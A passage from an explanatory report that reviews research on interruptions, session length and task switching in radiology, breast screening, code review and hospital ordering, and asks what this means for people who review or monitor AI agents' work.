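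If accuracy here means the share of correct verdicts, and both kinds of session had the same mix of cases, then the specialists caught about 65% of the cancers in both, while their false alarm rate rose from about 25% to about 30%. On those assumptions, their judgement got worse (d′ fell from roughly 1.1 to 0.9), but the result was more unnecessary recalls, not more missed cancers. Doubt may have led to more flags here because a specialist who is unsure can always order another test. A code reviewer under pressure to let work through might instead approve it when in doubt.

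### Reviewing code

Code review is the closest of these tasks to checking an agent's work, but there is little experimental evidence on it. *Breaking the Flow* (Ma, Huang and Leach, 2024) studied 20 computer science students in a room set up as an office. In two hours, each student wrote part of a noughts-and-crosses game, answered questions about short programs and reviewed changes to a program of about 250 lines.

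Each task had one to three interruptions at random moments, and there were six kinds. Four were pop-up messages: an invitation from the lead researcher to another experiment, an advertisement for a seminar, a request for meeting times and a reminder about a survey. The other two were visits, one from a student checking on progress and one from a professor who wanted to arrange a meeting.

The results differ by task:

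- **Writing.** Ma and colleagues report no effect of interruptions on speed or on the quality of the code. Heart-rate measurements suggested more stress around interruptions during writing than during the other two tasks, but the tasks came in a fixed order, so the students may simply have relaxed as the session went on.
- **Comprehension.** The invitation and the request for meeting times, both of which seemed to come from someone in authority, each added more than two and a half minutes to a problem. Interruptions more than doubled the time spent on the easiest problem and had no reliable effect on the other two. Ma and colleagues subtracted the length of the visits but mention no such correction for the pop-ups, so some of the extra time may have gone on reading and answering them.
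- **Review.** Neither pop-ups nor visits had a reliable effect on time by themselves, but certain combinations did. Students who saw the seminar advertisement finished about 30 minutes sooner if they also had a visitor than if they did not.

A visitor is very unlikely to make a reviewer half an hour faster. The 20 students were spread over many combinations of interruptions, so it is more likely that some combinations happened to go to fast workers.

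In the review task, each student had to accept or reject seven small changes, of which two fixed existing faults and five introduced new ones. Ma and colleagues knew the right answer for every change, so they could have reported how many decisions were correct. They reported only how long the review took, so their experiment gives no evidence on whether interrupted reviewers let more faults through.

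### Does extra time protect accuracy?

Williams and Drew think their students stayed accurate by spending more time. The students were told to be as accurate as possible and were free to search parts of the lung again. Williams and Drew point out that working radiologists rarely have that freedom, and may stop early and miss something if the time for each case is fixed.

The students spent 14 of their 197 seconds, or about 7%, making up for the interruption, and they found a little over four nodules per scan. If they found nodules at a steady rate, a time limit that removed those 14 seconds would have made them miss about 0.3 more nodules per scan, or one more in every three or four scans. The actual number would probably be smaller, because people tend to find the least in the last few seconds of a search.

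Drew and colleagues describe three ways a radiologist can resume an interrupted case. She can start again, which takes longest but gives her a second look at what she had already checked. She can carry on from where she thinks she stopped, which takes no extra time but risks leaving something out. Or she can retrace her last few steps before going on, which takes some extra time but protects against omissions unless her memory is badly wrong. None of the radiologists in their study started again, and the results fit retracing best. A deadline would make carrying on, the riskiest option, more tempting.

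The experiment closest to having a fixed time limit tested writing. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2014) had 54 students outline and write three essays, interrupting them while they outlined one, while they wrote another and not at all during the third. According to Memory Key's *interruptions impact quality creative work*, students had 12 minutes, and every three minutes they had to spend one minute on a sum or word puzzle, which did not count towards the limit. Independent graders, using a six-point scale, gave lower marks to the interrupted essays. Students could not take extra time to recover from the interruptions.

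The time explanation predicts this. However, a follow-up experiment that allowed 20 minutes, eight more than in the first experiment, produced a similar loss. If a shortage of time were the whole problem, the extra time should have reduced the loss. Writing an essay also requires producing ideas, and a lost idea may never come back, whereas a reviewer's material is still on the screen.

Alajaji and colleagues added time pressure in their third diagnostic experiment for this reason. After each case, a green bar showed how many cases remained and a red bar showed how much time was left, with messages such as "Fast, but you are still behind schedule." The feedback was false and showed every resident as behind schedule, regardless of their actual speed. Residents spent about 90 seconds per case, compared with about 10 minutes in the second experiment, though that experiment tested different people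 from a different specialty. The interrupted group still scored no worse than the uninterrupted group, and if anything slightly better.

That result is weaker evidence against the time explanation than it seems, because the pressure was only a warning and the computer never cut anyone off. The interrupted residents took about 15 seconds (19%) longer per case than the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it shows that they were still free to spend extra time if they needed it. The experiment tested whether people feel able to take extra time under pressure, not what happens when they have no extra time.

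Other results show that extra time is not always enough to prevent mistakes. Alonso and colleagues set no time limit, and people searched for longer when the target changed, yet they still made more mistakes. Searching longer can make up for forgetting where one has looked, but it doesn't help someone who has forgotten what she was looking for. In the letter search, Radović and colleagues allowed ten seconds, far more than people usually used. People took longer but still missed more Es, and they stopped before the time ran out. The radiologists in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues were also slower, and worse at finding subtle cases.

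People may also speed up when they get used to interruptions. In a letter-search task, Radović and colleagues found that the group interrupted most often responded faster overall than the group interrupted least often (2.6 seconds versus 2.9), with no difference in accuracy. Interrupted people also worked faster in the email experiment by Mark and colleagues. When reviewing a long diff, however, working faster could lead people to miss more errors.

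None of these researchers compared interrupted and uninterrupted checking both with no time limit and with a deadline that ended the work. The idea that a deadline turns delay into missed errors is plausible and has indirect support from the essays, but it remains unproven for review.

### Could small samples and easy material hide the losses?

The experiment with phone calls to radiologists was too small to show whether the calls reduced accuracy. In the first pair of cases, the accuracy figures work out to 8 correct readings out of 18 with a call and 11 out of 18 without. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 56 percentage points to a gain of about 22. Drew and colleagues write that the call had no effect on accuracy, but their data are also consistent with a very large loss. They acknowledge that they did not design the study to detect a small one.

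The chest-scan experiment had only a few more people but is far more informative, because each student searched 20 scans with about six nodules in each, and Williams and Drew compared each student's performance with and without interruptions. The same calculation for their first experiment puts the largest plausible loss at about 0.12 extra misses per scan, or 2% of the nodules, so a small sample is not a good explanation for that result. The diagnostic experiments differ in how large a loss their results leave plausible. In the first, the interrupted group could have lost 0.2 points on the two-point scale without the experiment detecting it. In the third, even with only 30 residents, a loss of more than about three percentage points would be hard to reconcile with the scores.

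A loss of accuracy can be hard to detect when the task is so easy that nearly everyone gets nearly everything right. That might apply to the people who searched for the same object throughout, who were correct 93% of the time. It does not apply to the students, who missed about 30% of the nodules, or to the residents, who earned less than half of the available marks.

But a hard task may demand little memory. A faint nodule is difficult to see, yet a student can still recognise one after forgetting everything about the last minute. In *The influence of task interruption on individual decision making* (1999), Speier, Valacich and Vessey reported two experiments in which interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and worsened them on complex ones. Decisions on complex tasks suffered more when interruptions were more frequent or had unrelated content. Speier, Vessey and Valacich later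 found the same difference between simple and complex tasks in *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation*. Together with the results on changing targets and subtle X-rays, this supports the idea that easy material conceals the losses interruptions cause, as long as "easy" means that a person has little to keep in mind.

Some results do not fit. Ma and colleagues found the largest delay on their easiest comprehension problem, though they measured time there and Speier and colleagues measured decision quality. Interruptions with unrelated content were also worse for the decision-makers, while the radiologists lost more time to a call about another patient's scan than to a paper form. The call also took longer than the form, so Drew and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

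*A registered report on interruptions during visual search* (Seeligmüller, Wolfe and Röer, 2026) describes a planned larger test that could settle part of this question. The plan is to interrupt 84 people with a 15-second memory task, a sample large enough to detect a fairly small effect. Each person will do searches with zero, one, two or four targets, and overlooked targets will be counted separately from wrong choices and repeated choices. The study will also vary how hard the interrupting material is to see and how much of it people must remember, two factors that earlier experiments tended to change together.

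The interruptions may have been too mild. Most lasted between a few seconds and a couple of minutes and happened once per case. Radiologists told Drew and colleagues that the phone call and the form were mild compared with what they face at work. They said the worst interruptions are repeated ones and those that take them out of the reading room, after which they often restart the case.

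## Are short review sessions worse than long ones?

A reviewer who checks three small pull requests, takes a break and then checks three more leaves nothing half-finished, so she has no train of thought to lose. If she misses more errors than she would in one long session, the cause must be the length of her sessions. For example, she might need to review a few items to warm up. Psychologists have mostly worried about the opposite, that people get worse the longer they work.

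Breast screening is the best source of evidence on session length. Hospitals have recorded the time and outcome of millions of readings, and readers usually take breaks between one woman's mammograms and the next.

### The vigilance decrement and the rules built on it

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and look for jumps of two positions instead of one. They got worse after half an hour, and he recommended 30-minute shifts for work that needs constant vigilance. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of a vigilance decrement to this work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 publications on the subject in a medical database, but only four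 studies of people doing their real jobs.

Official advice on how long screeners should work without a break rests mainly on expert opinion, according to *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021). British guidance on cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. European guidelines from 2006 indicated that mammogram readers' performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes, which implies batches of at most 120 mammograms.

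Airport screeners in the European Union may view X-ray images of bags for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, call this limit a precaution without clear evidence. In their simulated test, screeners worked for 60 minutes without getting worse, whether or not they took 10-minute breaks, though the breaks reduced distress. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, then observed screeners at an airport for four months. Some kept to 20 minutes, and others could continue for up to 60. According to a summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the two groups detected the same share of simulated threats, but performance declined over time when bags came through quickly.

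### A million women in England

In English breast screening, two readers separately decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order. If readers get worse towards the end of a batch, both are at their worst for the same women.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested the simple remedy of having the second reader go through the batch backwards. They randomly assigned batches covering 1,194,147 women to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, so reversing the order made almost no difference to detection.

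There may have been no decline to remedy. Over the first 40 cases of a batch, the first reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, while the odds of detecting a cancer hardly changed. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so detection might have declined later.

In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's time stamps to study longer sessions, joining batches that a reader had examined in succession. They counted 20 minutes without a recorded decision as a break. Their analysis covers 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. It also includes 2,046 cancers that were found through symptoms within three years of screening, some of which both readers may have missed.

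Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest of those recall rates is 28,400 recalls a year. Neither the cancer detection rate nor sensitivity fell measurably, even after most readers had been reading for more than two hours.

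A small decline in detection is still quite possible, however. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a best estimate of about 8% fewer detections, with a range from 21% fewer to 3% more. The large drop that Mackworth's results might suggest is unlikely.

Nobody assigned readers to long or short sessions, so the fall in recalls could have another cause. For example, the women near the top of a list may have differed from those near the bottom. But the trial reversed the order of some batches, and recalls fell over the session in both directions. If the women at the top had simply looked more suspicious, readers who started from the bottom would have recalled more women as they went on.

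Another possibility is that quick readers with low recall rates chose longer sessions. Most of the readers remaining at the 200th case would then be these quick readers, so the average recall rate would fall even if no individual's rate changed. To check this, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, and recall still fell for every minimum they tried.

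Breaks partly undid the change. After a break of at least eight hours, readers' recall rate started at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. After all breaks of 20 minutes or more, it fell from 4.7% to 3.2% over the same number of cases. The second set of figures includes the overnight breaks, so comparing the two sets understates the difference between short and long breaks. In a separate comparison, readers were less inclined to recall women after a break of under an hour than after one of more than 12 hours.

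A reader who took a 20-minute break after every ten cases would therefore stay near the beginning of the curve all day. She would work more slowly and recall more healthy women for further tests, but the English data give no evidence that she would miss more cancers.

### Three million readings in Norway

Backmann and colleagues studied 2,937,312 readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists and treated a gap of at least 15 minutes as a break. They estimated performance at different positions in a batch, adjusting for the time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their estimates.

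| Position in batch | Cancers flagged per 10,000 readings | False alarms per 10,000 readings | Sensitivity | d′ | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 540 | 88.6% | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 39 | 490 | 87.7% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 37 | 430 | 85.9% | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 34 | 330 | 82.4% | 2.8 | 0.45 |

Between positions 10 and 150, false positives fell from 5.4% to 4.3% of readings and sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. Per 10,000 readings, a radiologist flagged about 3 fewer cancers and raised about 110 fewer false alarms.

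Those three cancers may not all have been misses. Backmann and colleagues could identify a miss only if the other radiologist flagged the same woman and tests confirmed cancer. Such misses rose by only 0.6 per 10,000 readings, which could be chance. The rest of the drop could have occurred because fewer cancers happened to be late in the batches, or because both radiologists missed some of them. Joint misses are a concern because both radiologists normally read in the same order. The study had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, and the English data are stronger on this point.

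The raw Norwegian figures make short sessions look far better at finding cancer than they are. In batches of a single case, radiologists correctly flagged a cancer in 47.7 of every 1,000 readings, 13 times the rate of 3.6 in batches of more than 120. The first three cases of longer batches also had an unusually high rate, 7.2 per 1,000.

Backmann and colleagues think the radiographer who took the images, or the first reader, sometimes alerted a radiologist to a suspicious case, which the radiologist then opened first or by itself. Those sessions were short because someone already suspected cancer. The practice also removes cancers from later positions, which makes long batches look worse. The researchers therefore left the first three positions out of their adjusted estimates.

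Anyone who studies agent review from usage logs could make the same mistake. If a developer opens a single pull request because a colleague said the login page is broken, the log will show a very short session with an error in it.

Sensitivity fell in Norway but held steady in England. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to flag anything, but that English readers had been recalling women with such faint signs that a stricter threshold excluded few cancers. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Norwegian radiologists flagging a larger share of women to begin with, although the two programmes define a flag differently and screen at different intervals. English readers also took longer over each case, which may have kept their sensitivity from falling.

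A simpler explanation is that the results are compatible. Norwegian radiologists flagged 10% fewer cancers at position 200 than at position 10. The English odds ratio gives a best estimate of 8% fewer, with a confidence interval that easily includes 10%.

### Better judgement or a stricter threshold?

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe their readers as more accurate later in a session. The readers did make a larger share of correct decisions, but not necessarily because they had become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. When 99% of women are healthy, a reader who recalls fewer of them for further tests will usually be right more often.

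The Norwegian radiologists seem to have changed almost nothing but their threshold. Their discrimination, d′, stayed at about 2.8 throughout, while c more than doubled. Ben differs from Ana in the same way, with equal skill but a stricter threshold. The English readers' threshold also rose, with no corresponding change in d′.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this with a model of search in which two separate limits change as a session continues. The reader needs more evidence before calling a spot suspicious, and she gives up looking sooner. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only about 17% of the fall in correctly flagged cancers.

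The prevalence effect, in which people who rarely meet a target come to expect it less and so report it less, may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. A radiologist who has just passed 100 healthy women may expect the next to be healthy too. However, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six laboratory studies in which abnormal cases were far more common than in screening. Where half the cases were abnormal, people still shifted towards answering "normal" over sets of 60 to 100 images.

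The size of the change varied widely. Sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 over 100 chest CT scans. In the CT study, the software scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down. No such shift occurred in sessions of 27 or 50 mammograms, and in the shortest sessions readers improved on both abnormal and normal cases. Most of these studies used only a few case orders, so some of the apparent change may reflect harder cases coming at certain points.

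Researchers are now asking whether the vigilance decrement is partly a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a fall in the detection rate can come from such a shift or from a loss of ability, and that many of the usual tasks produce too few false alarms to tell the two apart. If false alarms are already close to zero, a person who becomes more cautious makes fewer correct detections with almost no change in false alarms, which looks like a loss of ability.

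*The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes how Thomson and colleagues tested this argument. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some of them named creatures without four legs, which are much easier to mistake for targets. Over all the words, both groups seemed to lose discrimination over time. But when Thomson and colleagues compared only the four-legged creatures with the other creatures, the loss of discrimination disappeared and the stricter threshold remained. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decrement as an open question.

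Reviewers may do worse on the first few cases of a session. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024) studied 121,652 examinations by tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers, in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*. Fifteen radiologists raised false alarms on 15.5% of the first examinations in a batch and 10.5% of examinations after the first three. Sensitivity did not differ significantly (82.6% and 84.2%). On those figures, d′ rises from about 2.0 to 2.3, which would be a real improvement in judgement within a few minutes.

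Adjusting for patients, time of day and other factors removed more than half of that fall, leaving a drop from 11.5% to 9.4%. Abbey and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to perceptual adaptation, in which radiologists' vision adjusts to the kind of image they are viewing. Iima and Satake, in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, add that radiologists may also be calibrating their decision threshold. Either way, someone who never reviews more than two or three items at a time would do all her work in this warm-up period.

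Some readers become more likely to flag things as a session goes on. Bernstein and colleagues compared nine radiologists who had at least five years of experience since training with nine who had less. According to The Hospitalist, the less experienced group's odds of calling a woman back for more tests rose by 11.5% with each hour of reading. Tiredness or uncertainty may lead a novice to ask for another test, while a long run of healthy cases makes an expert more relaxed.

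### Protected blocks and planned rests

Clinics had reasons to favour long sessions before these analyses. Backmann and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which radiologists who read screening mammograms in uninterrupted batches recalled fewer women without detecting fewer cancers.

In one of them, radiologists had been reading screening mammograms between telephone calls, procedures and other patients' scans. The clinic then set aside time to read them in batches. The recall rate fell from 20.1% of 7,984 examinations to 16.2% of 1,538, and cancer detection rose from 5.6 to 7.2 per 1,000. The second detection rate represents only about 11 cancers, too few to show whether protected time helped radiologists find more. The change also combined longer sessions with fewer interruptions, so their effects can't be separated, and other things at the clinic may have changed over the same period.

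The other study compared batch reading with reading each woman's images while she waited. AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification* reports that immediate reading led to significantly more recalls, but cancer detection rates did not differ significantly (0.49% for immediate reading and 0.43% for batch reading). The researchers attributed the extra recalls to pressure and distraction, and also to the convenience of having the patient on hand. A radiologist who can take another image in five minutes has less reason to decide from the first set.

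Based on this kind of evidence, the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* advises clinics to provide a dark, quiet room and uninterrupted time, and gives a range of 40 to 100 scans per sitting. The evidence supports this advice as a way to reduce unnecessary recalls, but it doesn't show that radiologists who read in long blocks find more cancers.

Planned breaks seem to reduce readers' fatigue more than they improve accuracy. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 experienced readers examined 40 tomosynthesis cases, 19 of them malignant, in just under two hours. Twenty-one readers had breaks, scheduled every 40 minutes and typically lasting about eight minutes, and 24 had none. Those with breaks reported less fatigue (33% against 44%), and their blinks were slightly shorter and faster, a physical sign of alertness. Both groups judged 87% of cases correctly.

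There is one hint that readers did worse without a break. In the group without breaks, median sensitivity fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the last 20, while in the group with breaks it was 92.3% in both halves. With only nine or ten cancers in each half, the fall amounts to about one more missed cancer per reader, and it was not statistically significant. Partridge and colleagues also assigned breaks largely by hospital instead of at random. Their readers knew they were being tested on a set with many cancers, which might have kept them alert with or without a break.

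### From mammograms to agents' work

At the average speeds in the English study, ten minutes is enough to complete the screening decisions for roughly 8 to 11 women, but it may not be enough for one decision on a large pull request. The screening results therefore apply best to a reviewer who finishes each item before stopping, such as someone who clears a few small diffs between meetings. They have little bearing on Mira's problem, which is what she forgets when she leaves a review halfway through.

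Long sessions may also help less when people review agents' work. Mammograms look alike, so a radiologist's sense of what is normal carries over from one case to the next. An agent's user may go from a spreadsheet to a code change to a hotel booking, and could have to warm up again for each one. If the warm-up depends on seeing similar material, grouping an agent's outputs by type should help more than working longer. No breast-screening study has tested this directly.

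The largest difference between cancer screening and agent review is how often something is wrong. In Norway, the stricter threshold avoided about 37 false alarms for every cancer that a radiologist no longer flagged, and a second radiologist could catch some of the missed cancers. If a person reviewed 10,000 agent outputs, 2,000 of them faulty, and her sensitivity and false alarm rate changed as the Norwegian radiologists' did between positions 10 and 150, she would miss 54 more faults and raise 88 fewer false alarms. That is fewer than two false alarms avoided for each extra miss.

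If a false alarm means rereading a paragraph and a miss means a wrong payment, having fewer false alarms doesn't justify more misses, and the reviewer would do better to take breaks and stay suspicious. In practice, her threshold for flagging an error might rise less, because someone who keeps finding faults goes on expecting them. An agent that is nearly always right is more dangerous in this respect, because its reviewer sees a long run of sound cases, as a radiologist does.

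The old break rules may still suit live monitoring of agents. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think their readers avoided the vigilance decrement partly because a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, whereas a radar signal comes and goes. They also note that their readers could choose when to rest. A finished diff stays on the screen too, but a live view of an agent clicking through a website is closer to a radar screen, and someone who has been watching for 40 minutes may well miss the agent picking the wrong date.

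## What do hospital records show about switching and mistakes?

Clinicians on a hospital ward switch among several patients all day, much as a person supervising several agents switches among their tasks. This makes them a closer comparison than breast-screening readers, who usually finish one woman's images before opening the next. Hospital software logs the clinicians' clicks, so researchers can count switches over thousands of working days and see whether mistakes are more common when people switch more.

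### How a log reveals a switch or a mistake

An electronic health record keeps an audit log of the time, user and patient for every click that displays or changes patient data. Lou, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of clinician attention switching on workload and wrong-patient errors*, used these logs to measure switching. They treated clicks less than five minutes apart as one session and counted every move from one patient's chart to another within a session. If a nurse practitioner looks at Mr Adams's blood results, opens Mrs Brown's chart and then goes back to Mr Adams's, she has switched twice.

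This count leaves out phone calls, questions from colleagues and changes of task within one patient's chart. It also doesn't show why a doctor switched, so a doctor who works down her list in a planned order can have the same count as one whom nurses keep calling away.

Researchers look for wrong-patient orders, such as when a doctor orders a drug for Mrs Brown that was meant for Mr Adams. One respondent in a survey of Swiss physicians, *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (2026), described clicking on a patient's name and later realising that the previous patient's record was still open.

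The usual way to detect wrong-patient orders is a rule called retract-and-reorder, which flags any order that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports that 76.2% of the flagged orders are true wrong-patient errors. The rule also finds far more cases than voluntary reporting does. Jason Adelman, who devised it, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* that hospitals in one study received an average of nine voluntary reports a year. The rule found more than 5,000 cases in a year at one large medical centre.

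But the rule counts only mistakes that the clinician corrected within minutes, so the count depends on both how many errors people make and how many they catch. Suppose clinicians make 100 wrong-patient orders in a quiet month and catch 80. In a month with more switching, they make 120 and again catch 80. The count would be the same for both months, although uncaught errors had doubled from 20 to 40.

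### Switching, messages and wrong-patient orders

Lou and colleagues applied both measures to a year of shifts in four surgical intensive care units in St Louis. Computer work was highly fragmented. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants had a median of 22 sessions in a 12-hour shift. Sessions typically lasted about ten minutes, with about three switches between patients in each.

These clinicians made 116 wrong-patient orders in 340,305 ordering sessions, or about 34 per 100,000. Lou and colleagues compared low switching (4.0 switches per 100 actions) with high switching (8.6), adjusting for the number of patients and orders. The error rate was 28% higher with high switching (95% confidence interval 4% to 55%), or roughly ten extra errors per 100,000 ordering sessions. Clinicians also spent about 17 more minutes per shift in the records when switching was high.

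The adjustment accounted for how many patients a clinician had, but not how ill they were. An unstable patient could make a nurse practitioner switch charts more often and also raise the risk of a mistake.

Messages are one likely reason for switching. Xia, Lew and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, studied 50,027 clinician-days, each one clinician's work on one day, at 14 hospitals in Missouri and Illinois. The clinicians used a messaging tool built into the health record and switched charts a median of 107 times a day. They switched more on days when several message conversations overlapped, even after adjustment for the number of messages and patients:

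| Most conversations at once | Extra chart switches per day | Extra minutes in the record per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| 4 or more | 41.6 | 54.8 |

The comparison days had no overlapping conversations. Xia and colleagues counted a conversation as active from the clinician's first message in it that day to the last, so a question at 9 a.m. and a thank-you at 4 p.m. would make it active for seven hours. A longer working day allows more overlaps and more chart switches, whether or not the messages divide the clinician's attention. The study did not measure errors.

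*Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* (Lou, Lew and colleagues, 2024) measured wrong-patient orders in the same 14 hospitals over the same three months. Of 75,546 clinician-days, 295 (0.4%) included such an error. The odds of an error were 10% higher on days with 61 messages than on days with none (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.20). Because errors were so rare, this amounts to about four more clinician-days with an error in every 10,000.

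The odds ratio was 1.20 for attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge of patients, and 1.18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Trainees handled the most messages, but messages were not clearly associated with their errors (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.74 to 1.12). Lou and colleagues suggest that people who message constantly may be harder to disrupt, or that trainees use messages differently.

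Outside hospitals, *Evaluation of Attention Switching and Duration of Electronic Inbox Work* (Lieu, Warton and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,275 primary care doctors in California. On a full workday, the doctors switched into or out of their electronic inbox 79 times and spent 64 minutes on it. Looking up a patient's chart to answer a message did not count as a switch. Doctors with more messages switched more.

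Lieu and colleagues found that doctors who opened each message 1.91 times on average spent 4.6 minutes less per day on the inbox than those who opened each one 1.52 times, although they had expected repeated opening to take longer. Returning to a message may still add time. The comparison held the total number of switches constant, and more switches went with more inbox time, so the added time may have been counted as an effect of switching. Neither they nor Xia and colleagues measured errors.

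### Watching nurses and doctors at work

An audit log can't show that a colleague has walked up to the desk, but an observer can record it. For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 98 nurses prepare and give medicines on six wards in Sydney, then compared what each nurse had done with the patient's medication chart.

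In unadjusted figures, nurses made a clinical error, such as giving the wrong dose, in 25.3% of drug administrations without an interruption and 38.9% of those with three. The rate over all administrations was 25.0%, so errors must have been about as common with one or two interruptions as with none, and increased only with more.

Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, followed 36 emergency doctors for 120 hours. Observers saw 28 of them write 239 medication orders. The doctors were interrupted 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. A pharmacist who had not seen the observers' notes then checked the orders and found 27 clinical errors, such as a drug that was unsafe for the patient's other illness, and 181 legal or procedural errors, such as a missing maximum dose.

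The table gives the error rate with each kind of disruption as a multiple of the rate without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| While prescribing, the doctor was | Clinical errors | Legal or procedural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 2.82 (1.23 to 6.49) | 1.08 (0.77 to 1.51) |
| Multitasking | 1.91 (0.79 to 4.65) | 1.86 (1.35 to 2.56) |

Westbrook and colleagues report that interruptions raised the rate of clinical errors and multitasking raised the rate of legal and procedural errors. They suggest that interruptions affect choosing the right drug more than writing it up correctly because choosing is harder. The evidence that the two kinds of error respond differently is weaker for multitasking, because its ratios for the two are almost the same. The ratio for clinical errors is just less certain, because there were so few of them.

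Other estimates from the same model are hard to believe. Clinical errors were 16 times as frequent after a night of below-average sleep, and 56 times as frequent among the most junior doctors as among consultants (interval 4 to 761). The model includes many factors but is based on only 27 errors, so its estimate of 2.82 for interruptions could easily be far off too.

Task length is also a problem, because interrupted prescriptions would contain more errors even if the interruptions were harmless. A difficult prescription takes longer to write, so colleagues have more time to interrupt, and it also gives the doctor more to get wrong.

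A simulation avoids this problem because the experimenter decides who gets interrupted. Santomauro and colleagues had intensive care nurses prepare and give medicines in a simulation, and nurses who were interrupted more made more clinical errors and procedural failures. This is better evidence that interruptions cause mistakes than any of the observational results, at least for mistakes people make while carrying out a task.

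### A trial that limited open records

In 2016, US safety guidance recommended letting clinicians open only one chart at a time, which could reduce wrong-patient orders if switching between charts causes them. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) traces this advice partly to a 2013 study in which clinicians described switching to another patient's record to deal with an interruption, then mistakenly placing the next order in that record.

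Adelman and colleagues tested the remedy in a randomised trial published in 2019. From October 2015 to April 2017, they assigned 3,356 clinicians at a large health system in New York to a limit of either one or four open records. The clinicians placed more than 12 million orders in about 4.5 million order sessions, each a series of orders for one patient. The researchers used retract-and-reorder to count sessions with a wrong-patient order.

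| Setting | Errors per 100,000 sessions: one record | Errors per 100,000 sessions: up to four | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.20) |
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.11) |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70 to 1.28) |

The limit made no significant difference in any setting. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between limiting the number of open records* (2021) summarises a later study of intensive care doctors working remotely, which also found no significant reduction in errors from limiting open records. Weatherford and colleagues add that limits seemed to create new hazards, since some clinicians got around them by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. They and the other editors of the US guidance have now removed the recommendation to limit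 open records.

Retract-and-reorder is probably sensitive enough to have detected an effect if there were one. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that at a children's hospital system, the odds of a flagged order were 40% lower when the record included the patient's photograph.

The trial is strong evidence that limiting clinicians to one open record does not reduce mistakes, but much weaker evidence that switching is harmless. Adelman and colleagues varied how many records a clinician could have open at once. A clinician limited to one can still switch all day by closing one patient's chart and opening another's, and can still be interrupted.

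The limit also could not have affected most order sessions, because clinicians who were allowed to open four records had only one open in 66.2% of them. Among inpatient clinicians the figure was 53.7%, so a limit of one could have made a difference in at most 46.3% of sessions. The confidence interval for inpatient care allows for a reduction in errors of up to 11%. If errors were spread evenly over the sessions, an 11% reduction would mean that the limit prevented about 24% of errors in the sessions it affected (11 divided by 46.3). Removing the 28% excess that Lou and colleagues found in intensive care would reduce errors by about 22%. The trial therefore can't rule out an effect of that size, even if having several records open were the same as switching.

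### Busy places and busy days

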